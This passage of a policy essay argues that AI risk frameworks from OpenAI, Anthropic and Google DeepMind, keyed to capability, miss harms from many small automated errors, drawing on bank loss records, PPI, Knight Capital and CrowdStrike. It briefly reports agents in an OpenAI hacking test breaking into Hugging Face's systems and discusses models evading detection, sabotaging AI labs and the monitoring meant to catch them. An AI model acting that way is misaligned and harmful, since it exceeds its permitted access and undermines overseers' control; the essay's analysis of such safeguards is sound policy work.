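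OpenAI describes the document's "risk tiers" almost entirely by what a model can do. Tier 2 for loss of control, for example, requires a model that roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection. A model could issue a million bad refunds without either ability. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does this after choosing which categories to cover, so the refunds would still be excluded.

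### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic deals with statutory figures such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents. Without a number there is no dispute over how to count incidents, but the examples suggest a threshold at least as high as OpenAI's.

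Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's lists four entries under "capability or usage threshold", one of which depends heavily on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems need only a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge to meet it. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply soonest to AI used inside the major AI companies, where it could influence how those companies train and test its successors.

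A company can write a threshold that depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access. But to meet that threshold, the system must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A payments agent with access to a million bank accounts meets the conditions on reliance and access, but it has hardly any way to cause such an outcome.

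Anthropic's other three rows concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, and automated research. For all four rows, the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also requires Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, taking safeguards into account. These reports go beyond test scores, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

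Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, several of these depend on likely consequences as well as capability, and are reached only if a model gives enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. That version also added a level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The new level covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions. The two companies thus reached opposite conclusions about whether a threshold could deal with much the same kind of spread-out harm. Google DeepMind's level still requires a powerful ability to manipulate, so it wouldn't cover a simple system that makes the same small mistake everywhere it is used.

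### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold limits risk directly, for example by requiring that a model not raise the yearly chance of a certain disaster above a certain figure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard risk thresholds as more principled and capability thresholds as easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend that a company use both by deciding how much risk it accepts, working out from that which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

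An example with invented numbers shows how a company can derive a capability threshold from a limit on severe harm. The company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a mass poisoning. Its experts think that ten groups will try each year. The model may then give each group at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, since ten such chances add up to 1 in 10,000. The company looks for the test score that corresponds to that much help and uses it as the capability threshold.

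The company accounts for the number of attempts when it calculates its score, but not afterward. If a hundred groups try instead of ten, the yearly risk is ten times higher and the model still passes. Capability thresholds can therefore understate the effect of volume even for the dangers they suit best. A careful company would revisit its assumptions as more people gained access.

The same method gives a different kind of threshold for the benefits agent. If the agency accepts €100,000 of expected harm a year, then with an error rate of one in 10,000 and a loss of €500 per error, it reaches that limit at two million refusals. The model's ability stays the same while the volume varies, so the natural trigger for extra safeguards is a number of refusals. A capability threshold is one way to put a risk threshold into practice, and it fits cases where the model's ability changes.

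### The case for thresholds set by capability

There are good arguments for capability thresholds. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It estimates that its new system for monitoring its strongest models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. If payment errors triggered the same safeguards as bioweapons, a company would either spend heavily on safeguarding refunds or, more likely, weaken the safeguards until it could afford to use them everywhere.

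OpenAI also says that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its framework's threshold, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The agency is usually better placed than the model developer to prevent a benefits error, because it decides how many claims to process, who checks them and when to stop the system. It also knows benefits law, which OpenAI has no particular reason to know.

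Another advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it, while nobody knows how many actions customers will run until they have run them. For some dangers, such as a model helping someone release a new pathogen, an accurate count of incidents would come too late to be of much use.

Events in 2026 support this part of the defence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training,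 OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws while taking it. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The threshold therefore worked as intended, making a company slow down before the model hurt anyone outside it. But OpenAI did not fully follow the framework, which called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller runs under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document being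 rewritten dates to 2023.

Finally, Koessler and colleagues prefer to rely on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. The mass-poisoning example above depends on guesses about how many groups would try and how often they would succeed. A company that wanted to release its model could adjust either guess until the estimate suited it, whereas test results are harder to manipulate.

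### How much of the defence survives

The argument for basing thresholds on severe harm is sound, at least for what the frameworks are meant to do. A company can reasonably reserve its most expensive safeguards for weapons and major cyberattacks even though refunds also go wrong. But a government or customer would be wrong to read "below the High threshold" as "safe to connect to the payments system", because the framework doesn't provide that assurance.

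The appeal to other safety work is weaker. For persuasion, OpenAI lists rules on how its models should behave, bans on political manipulation, investigations of misuse and support for legislation. Much of this concerns people with bad intentions, but an agency with a faulty eligibility rule breaks no usage policy. The framework also sets no thresholds at which lesser harms would trigger a response fixed in advance, which is much of what makes a tier useful. The argument that the agency is better placed is a good one, but it moves the duty to the agency, where the EU's filter or the definition of an AI system may remove it.

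Testing before release works well for some abilities and poorly for others. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI considers monitoring after release better than prior tests for many manipulation risks. Companies that accept this for manipulation can't object in principle to thresholds that depend on what happens after release.

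OpenAI went further in that direction after agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their internet access and expanded its monitoring. The new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

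These measures would also limit the damage from a shared fault. An agent that wrongly deleted one record a second would delete 3,600 in that hour, instead of 86,400 in a day. But OpenAI requires the monitoring in training and evaluations only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A weaker model with the same access could delete records just as fast. For plain deletions, a company could use a much cheaper safeguard than a 20 per cent monitoring system, such as a cap on deletions per minute, so the cost argument is weak there.

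The argument about unreliable estimates applies to rare catastrophes but not to frequent errors. Caputo and colleagues, whose proposals came out of a 2025 meeting in Oxford, wanted tiers to go beyond capability and reflect expected harm. For bioweapons that means putting numbers on guesses, but for benefits refusals an agency can check a sample. If it reviews 100,000 refusals and finds ten wrong, the true error rate very probably lies between 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 5,400. At a minute per refusal and €20 an hour, the review costs about €33,000. The resulting estimate is precise enough to set a limit on volume, and much more precise than any estimate a developer can give of the chance of a pandemic.

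The difficulty arises again with shared faults, because the agency can't use a sample of past refusals to estimate the rate of bad updates that haven't happened yet. So the Oxford proposal improves on capability thresholds when errors are frequent and scattered, but when one fault can affect everything, a cap on speed or duration is more useful than an estimate of probability.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the frameworks' approach to extreme harm. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, distinguishes decisive risk, in which an advanced AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption, interact over years and weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

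Reviewing capabilities one at a time is badly suited to harm that many systems cause together, because each contribution can fail the criteria for severity and novelty while the combination meets both. Such harm could still meet OpenAI's criterion about time, which accepts harms that are either instantaneous or irremediable, since an accumulated collapse could be irremediable. The main problem is again measurability, because no test of a single model would reveal the combined effect of thousands of systems from different companies.

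Kasirzadeh refutes the assumption that extreme harm must arrive in one event, but doesn't estimate how likely it is to build up gradually. A company can't set a threshold using only the distinction between sudden and gradual harm. The argument also has little bearing on the million payment errors, which matter because people lost $2 billion, whether or not the errors bring a society closer to collapse. Detecting either a gradual move toward collapse or the accumulation of small losses would require counting small failures across many organisations. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a $2,000 payment error would not be one of them.

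## Bank loss records: frequent small errors and rare large losses

Banks have counted small failures across many organisations for more than twenty years. They record mistyped payments and billion-euro settlements in the same categories, so researchers can compare the harm from frequent small errors with that from rare large ones, at least when the harm is financial.

### Why banks record their mistakes

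An operational loss comes from outside events or from failed processes, people or systems, rather than from bad loans or market moves. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) dates regulators' interest in such losses to the 1990s, when the trader Nicholas Leeson caused the British bank Barings to collapse. Basel II, the international standard that followed, required banks to hold capital (money that absorbs losses) against operational risk as well as bad loans.

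Under Basel II, a bank could set its capital for operational losses at 15 per cent of its gross income, or at 12 to 18 per cent depending on the line of business. With its supervisor's approval, it could instead use its loss records to build its own model, which had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Regulators later moved to replace the banks' models with one standard formula. Aldasoro and colleagues see some support for this change in their results, since different methods gave capital ranging from 6 to 12 per cent of gross income.

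Each loss belongs to one of seven event types. EU reporting rules, which the UK copied into its own law, required banks to report the number of losses of each type, the total, the largest single loss and the sum of the five largest. Since 2002 ORX, an association of banks, has also pooled its members' losses anonymously, counting only those of at least €20,000. According to its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), the database holds 1,292,110 losses worth €674 billion.

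### Where the money goes

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) gives a full breakdown of losses by event type. It covers 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion from 119 banks. Most of the data stops at the end of 2007 or in March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis. The table uses yearly figures for losses of €20,000 or more.

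| Event type | What it covers | Share of losses | Share of money | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Theft or rule-breaking that involves staff | 4.2% | 6.1% | €437,000 |
| External fraud | Theft or fraud by outsiders | 26.3% | 8.0% | €91,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Injury claims, discrimination, labour disputes | 17.5% | 6.0% | €102,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | Broken duties to clients, flawed or unsuitable products | 18.2% | 52.4% | €866,000 |
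| Damage to physical assets | Disasters and attacks | 1.2% | 1.4% | €350,000 |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware, software, telecoms or power failures | 2.0% | 1.2% | €184,000 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions, processing errors, disputes with suppliers | 30.6% | 24.9% | €244,000 |

The loss category closest to the benefits script is "execution, delivery and process management", which covers everyday processing errors such as paying the wrong account. It accounted for the largest number of losses and a quarter of the money lost. The category "clients, products and business practices" includes aggressive selling, breaches of privacy and misuse of confidential information. It accounted for fewer than a fifth of the losses but more than half the money lost.

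A few firms account for much of that money. In corporate finance, where banks advise companies and sell their shares and bonds, about 100 losses a year from improper practices cost €2.6 billion, half the category's total. The Committee attributes the very high losses of 2002 to a few cases connected with accounting fraud at corporate clients. At the typical bank, processing errors cost more than improper practices.

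The shares also depend on which years the Committee looked at. In its previous exercise, which covered 2001, damage to physical assets made up 29 per cent of the money lost because of the September 11 attacks. In the 2008 exercise, it made up 1 per cent.

Sorting the losses by size shows how much of the money a few of them account for.

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Total | Share of money |
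|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20,000 | 9,897,083 | €12.2 billion | 19% |
| €20,000 to €1 million | 152,131 | €13.3 billion | 21% |
| €1 million to €100 million | 3,541 | €17.0 billion | 27% |
| €100 million or more | 41 | €21.8 billion | 34% |

These totals are higher than €59.6 billion because they include money that the banks later recovered. The losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Out of ten million losses, 41 cost almost twice as much as the 9.9 million smallest.

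The figure for small losses is too low, however, because many banks don't record losses below a minimum. In North America the minimum was mostly between €5,000 and €10,000, and losses under €20,000 made up 8 per cent of the money lost at the typical bank. In Japan, where every bank's minimum was below €1,000, they made up 75 per cent. The Committee attributes part of this gap to the different minimums. It also removed records that combined many small losses, because it was studying individual events. That is reasonable, but it removes some of the evidence on whether small errors add up.

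### Everyday errors since 2008

ORX's *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2026) puts 2025 losses at over €13 billion, from more than 62,000 events. That was the lowest total in five years, although the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

ORX gives the full split of losses by event type only to members and buyers, but it has published some figures for 2023. According to its *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade* (2024), failed transactions and accounting errors cost banks almost €8 billion that year. These everyday processing errors made up about half of all losses, which totalled about €15.2 billion (65,411 losses averaging €231,651). Improper practices cost €3.2 billion, compared with an average of €8.5 billion over the previous five years and often more than €20 billion a year after the financial crisis.

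Everyday errors may not have overtaken rare disasters for good. The average loss in the whole ORX database is about €522,000, two and a half times the 2025 average of roughly €210,000. A period with few very large losses can mean that banks have improved, or that the next such loss hasn't happened yet.

### The yearly total as a sum of random losses

Many banks that built their own models used what specialists call the loss distribution approach, which treats the year's total as a sum:

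S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the random number of losses in the year, and each X is the random size of one loss. The bank uses its records to estimate how many losses to expect and how their sizes vary. A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each and adding them up. If it simulates a million years, the thousandth-highest total is the loss for a one-in-a-thousand year. The average total is the average number of losses multiplied by the average size, as in the expected-loss formula, but the model also estimates how far losses in a bad year can exceed that average.

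Suppose that a bank's losses start at €10,000 and that larger ones follow a Pareto law, a standard description of a heavy tail:

P(X > x) = (10,000 / x)^1.2

Under this law, about 6 per cent of losses exceed €100,000, one in 250 exceeds €1 million and one in 63,000 exceeds €100 million. The exponent, 1.2, is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The average loss is €10,000 × 1.2 / 0.2, or €60,000, so a thousand losses a year total €60 million on average.

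For the extreme year, there is a shortcut called the single-loss approximation. When the tail is this heavy, a disastrous year is usually an ordinary year plus one disastrous loss. The chance that the total exceeds some very high figure is then close to the chance that a single loss does, which is

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

where λ is the average number of losses a year. Setting this chance equal to p and solving for x gives

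x ≈ 10,000 × (λ / p)^(1/1.2)

With a thousand losses a year and p at one in a thousand, λ / p is a million. Raising that to the power 1/1.2 gives 100,000, so the extreme year costs about €1 billion. With ten thousand losses a year, the average yearly total is €600 million and the extreme year costs about €6.8 billion.

| | Average year | One-in-1,000 year | One-in-1,000 year if all losses were the same size |
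|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 losses averaging €60,000 | €60 million | €1 billion | €66 million |
| 10,000 losses averaging €60,000 | €600 million | €6.8 billion | €619 million |
| 1,000 losses averaging €600,000 | €600 million | €10 billion | €659 million |

The approximation ignores the rest of the year's losses. Adding their average raises the first two extreme figures to about €1.06 billion and €7.4 billion.

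The last column describes losses without a heavy tail. Even the worst year in a thousand is barely above the average, so a bank could budget for it as a routine expense. With the Pareto law, the worst year in a thousand costs more than ten times the average, and roughly five out of six years cost less than the average. A bank that looked only at its last five years would therefore probably underestimate its losses.

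The example assumes that:

- the losses are independent of one another and of how many there are
- the same law holds at every size, with no ceiling
- the extra losses that come with higher volume are of the same kind as the existing ones

It also assumes that the bank knows its tail index. With an index of 1.3 instead of 1.2, the extreme year costs about €410 million, and with 1.1 it costs about €2.8 billion. Few banks have enough large losses on record to tell these index values apart.

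The Basel figures suggest a heavier tail than the example. The banks had 34,180 losses of at least €100,000, 3,582 of at least €1 million, 374 of at least €10 million and 41 of at least €100 million. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of losses by a factor of nine or ten, which corresponds to a tail index just below 1. A Pareto law with such an index has no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, and these figures combine banks of very different sizes, so an individual bank's tail may be lighter. Even so, an average year is an unreliable basis for a tier when the data look like this.

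### When losses share a cause

Independence is the assumption that matters most for automated systems, and bank losses don't fully satisfy it either. Aldasoro and colleagues find that operational losses rise after credit booms because they become more frequent, and that they also grow after periods of very loose monetary policy.

Banks made only a modest allowance for large losses in different categories happening together. In the 2008 exercise, the typical bank with its own model held 8.3 per cent more capital than if it had assumed that the categories were fully independent, and 22.4 per cent less than if it had assumed that they all went wrong together.

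The last row of the table shows how a shared fault changes the effect of volume. If a bank processes ten times as many payments and makes ten times as many separate mistakes, its extreme year costs €6.8 billion. If it makes the same number of mistakes as before but each one affects ten times as many payments, the extreme year costs €10 billion. The average is €600 million in both cases. Automation probably moves a bank towards the second case, because a faulty program repeats its error on every payment it handles, as one did on share orders at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

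Faults can also spread between firms. According to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*, nearly a third of major incidents at financial firms came from a failure at a third party, such as an IT provider or another financial institution.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend this concern to AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They model a fleet of agents that share one underlying AI model and show that part of the extreme risk remains however large the fleet grows, because a fault in the shared model affects every agent. They treat a bad software update as this kind of shared fault. Their figures are illustrative, and they call fitting their risk model to real deployments an open problem, so the paper explains why bank-style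 averaging can fail for agents but not how often it will.

### The argument for watching the extreme

The concentration of losses in a few large events supports part of the case for capability thresholds. A supervisor with a small staff would have saved far more money by preventing the 41 largest losses in the Basel data than by preventing a similar number of small ones. Losses were concentrated in other years too. Financial IT reported from ORX's figures that the ten largest losses made up between 20 and 40 per cent of the yearly total over six years, and 29 per cent in 2021.

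Banks also hold capital against rare, large losses. Expected losses account for only about 11 per cent of operational risk capital at the typical bank in the Basel exercise. Most of the rest covers annual losses larger than any the bank has had.

A bank also can't learn much from its records about disasters it hasn't suffered, so banks write scenarios. Many banks in the 2008 exercise had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as recorded losses above that amount. AI companies similarly write threat models for attacks that have not happened. An objection to all thresholds based on imagined events would also apply to bank capital.

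Fraud figures give some further support. The number of external frauds that banks reported to ORX rose by 66 per cent in 2022, to a peak of 39,651. But according to ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*, the money lost to external fraud stayed relatively stable in the years around it, at an average of €2.9 billion, apart from an expensive 2020. A large increase in the count of a simple, repeated harm did not produce a comparable increase in its cost. (Banks report only frauds of €20,000 or more, so a wave of small ones could have gone unrecorded.)

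### Volume makes the extreme worse

A heavy tail makes a few events dominate, and it also makes volume matter more, because each additional loss is another chance of a disaster and the disasters are larger. In the example, where the tail index is 1.2, ten times as many losses multiply the cost of the extreme year by 10^(1/1.2), or 6.8. With lighter tails, the factor would be 3.2 at an index of 2 and 2.2 at an index of 3.

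A bank can reduce the cost of an extreme year by making fewer errors as well as smaller ones. Halving the size of every loss halves that cost, and halving the number of losses cuts it by 44 per cent. A tier system based only on the severity of a single event misses the benefit of reducing the number of errors.

The heavy tail is also a reason to watch for severe losses. Watching capable systems serves that purpose when an unusual ability makes a loss severe, as when a model helps someone make a pathogen. But in the Basel data, most of the money was lost through improper dealings with clients and processing errors, and neither mis-selling a product nor booking a trade wrongly needs rare skill. Corporate finance is a partial exception, because a few large deals accounted for its losses, and a system trusted with such deals would probably be capable.

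### Payment protection insurance

Some of the largest losses come from many small acts. Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after an accident, an illness or the loss of a job. British banks and other lenders sold it alongside loans, mortgages and credit cards. Many buyers could never have claimed on it, for example because they were self-employed, and some didn't know they had bought it.

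The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, estimated that firms sold up to 64 million payment protection insurance (PPI) policies, most of them between 1990 and 2010, and have paid about £38 billion in refunds and compensation since 2011. That averages about £590 per policy, though many buyers never complained and many who did got more. *ORX News*, which collects publicly reported operational losses, includes Santander's PPI bill.

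The 64 million policies sold over twenty years average almost 9,000 a day. A refund of £590 is far below the €20,000 at which banks report a loss to ORX, so an assessor who looked at one sale at a time would have found nothing worth recording. The loss became visible only once banks treated the sales as a common problem.

Current AI risk tiers would probably miss a loss like the one from PPI if software caused it. The total, roughly $50 billion, is fifty times the dollar threshold in California's SB 53, but twenty years of sales would hardly count as a single incident, and unsuitable selling usually isn't among the conduct the law lists. The total is also below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The EU's Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a system that recommended PPI to borrowers could fall outside it, depending on what else it did.

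PPI is an imperfect example of error because lenders earned a great deal from the policies, and their salespeople were often doing what the firm rewarded them for. A profitable fault is harder to stop than a bug because the people who could stop it have little reason to. PPI supports the claim that simple actions can add up to an enormous loss, but a cap on sales per day would have addressed only part of the problem.

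PPI is also only one case, though a very large one. The public figures from Basel and ORX don't separate large losses made up of many small acts from large losses on a single deal, so we can't use them to estimate how common the PPI pattern is. Corporate finance accounted for half the money lost to improper practices in the Basel data, so we can't assume that most large conduct losses look like PPI.

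### How far bank losses resemble AI failures

Banks have begun to treat AI as an operational risk. AI rose to fifth place in the 2026 poll of the industry's top operational risks, according to *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026). But the losses in bank records differ from AI failures in several ways that matter for risk tiers.

The ORX data include a loss only if it costs the bank money. While lenders were selling PPI, the harm to customers appeared in the lenders' books as income. Similarly, an agency that wrongly refuses a €500 benefit saves that money, and its accounts will never show a loss unless the claimant appeals. Records kept the same way would therefore undercount harm to people who don't know they can complain or can't afford to.

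The size of a single error also differs. One payment error at a bank can cost a few euros or many millions, so individual losses can have a heavy tail. A refusal by the benefits script can't cost more than €500, so only a fault that affects many refusals can cause a disastrous year. For systems like this one, the bank model is most useful if each X stands for a fault and all its consequences rather than one refusal.

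Banks are slow to find their faults, which makes this more serious. Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 700,000 losses at 74 banks and found that an average of 251 days passed between the start of an event and its discovery, and another 184 before the loss appeared in the books. If every refusal were wrong and the agency took 251 days to notice, the script would have refused about 688,000 valid claims, worth €344 million. An agency might notice a total failure much sooner, but a rule that was wrong for one group of claimants could easily go unnoticed that long. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that improper practices take longer to discover than most other events.

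Holding capital against losses doesn't carry over well to AI agents either. A bank that expects large refunds can set money aside to pay them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no real equivalent, and that an agent's owner has to decide which restrictions make its risk acceptable. In their model, detecting and reversing mistakes cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This result assumes that no reviewer can catch the irreversible action in time, but a firm can sometimes do so by requiring approval before the action takes effect. Approving a million small actions a year is expensive, as it was when a clerk had to review every refusal.

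There is also no good reason to apply the banks' numbers to AI. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow a Pareto law with an index near 1, and the 2008 data come from banks that mostly relied on their own staff and separate systems. The banks' method carries over better. They recorded losses by cause and kept track of both the number of losses and the largest ones. A benefits agency could do the same by logging every overturned refusal with the rule or software version that produced it. After a year it would know how many separate faults it had and how many claimants each had affected.

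## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: one faulty release repeated by machines

A benefits agency could start now to keep a record that ties every failure to its cause. Such records already exist for two large software failures. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024. AI caused neither failure. In both cases, a company released one faulty piece of software and machines repeated the fault.

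### The server that Knight missed

Knight was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. For each parent order it received, SMARS sent out one or more smaller child orders, depending on how many shares were on offer. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

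Knight intended the new code to replace an old routine called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Once Knight deleted the old routine, "yes" would start the new code.

Power Peg was also broken. It originally used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order and stop once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, and after that change the routine would no longer stop when an order was filled.

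SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. Installing the code in stages probably gave little protection, because the exchange's programme hadn't started, so the new function had no real orders to process.

Knight had one more chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

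### Forty-five minutes

Seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, resulting in 4 million trades, almost 19,000 per parent order, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

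Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, and Power Peg started running on those too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

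By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. The losses on these positions pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with another firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

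With Knight's figures, the shared-fault formula gives:

88,889 trades a minute × 45 minutes × $115 a trade = $460 million

Knight therefore lost about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The $115 is the total loss divided by the number of trades, so the formula describes the loss but does not predict it. At the average rate, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $51 million.

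The true rate was probably uneven, because the faulty orders increased when technicians removed the good code and Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. One stray order for about a hundred shares would hardly move a listed company's share price, but thousands can make each later trade more expensive. The formula treats the loss per action as fixed, so it leaves out this effect of volume on severity.

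### Limits checked before each order

Knight broke the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and began to apply in July 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
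- orders that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct control and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

These limits apply however sophisticated the software is, because the rule regulates access to the exchange. Orders from a strategy that learns from data, a routine left over from 2003 or a clerk typing by hand must all pass the same checks. The rule partly exempts brokers that only pass orders from one exchange to others, but even they must reject erroneous and duplicate orders. The EU AI Act's filter for narrow tasks sets no such minimum controls.

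Knight's controls mostly checked orders before they reached SMARS, and none compared the orders leaving SMARS with the ones that had gone in. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate, SMARS added nearly $2.5 million of positions every second, so it would have passed the limit in less than a second. A hypothetical firm-wide cap of $100 million would have stopped it after about 41 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same proportion of its positions as it actually did, it would have lost about $7 million.

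The market access rule had been in force for a year by then, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

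Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms still set unreasonable thresholds, while others judge each control separately and so miss a customer's total traffic across several connections. A volume cap can fail if it is badly set, but a supervisor can compare it with the firm's normal business without understanding the trading strategy.

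The EU has similar rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' controls after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms check orders before sending them, but that their practices are not always robust. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that ESMA expects firms to have "hard blocks" that automatically stop orders exceeding a limit, including a limit on how many times a strategy may repeat.

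Complexity still plays some part in the EU rules. Software that splits large orders counts as algorithmic trading, so the rules would cover SMARS but not a simple router that only chooses where to send an order. ESMA also accepts that firms with highly complex algorithms may need to test more extensively than others.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block what other programs do. An error there can crash the whole computer.

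CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and AI models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules, which tell the existing code what patterns to look for. The company describes these rules as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect attacks using named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The specification for the rules for detecting these attacks listed 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed for five months, because the test cases and the first real rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

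On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one with a specific condition for the 21st field. The company's automatic validator passed them because it was also written for 21 values. When the sensor next checked activity of this kind, it tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The code did not check the length of the list, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

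The company also did not release these rules in stages. It now sends each new one to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing at each stage to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike in effect had its own tiers. New sensor versions, including their AI models, went through performance tests, tests with deliberate faults and certification by Microsoft. Detection rules were configuration data, so the company could change them without releasing a new sensor version. It stress-tested each new type of rule with a sample, but relied largely on the validator to check later rules of that type. These simpler updates therefore received less testing, although they ran in the same sensitive part of Windows and reached the same computers.

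This is good evidence that people can underestimate the risk of simple changes, though CrowdStrike had a reason for its lighter process. Attackers change their methods quickly, and releasing a new rule in stages leaves some customers unprotected for longer. CrowdStrike's new system accepts part of that delay to limit how many computers a bad rule can crash.

### What the outage cost

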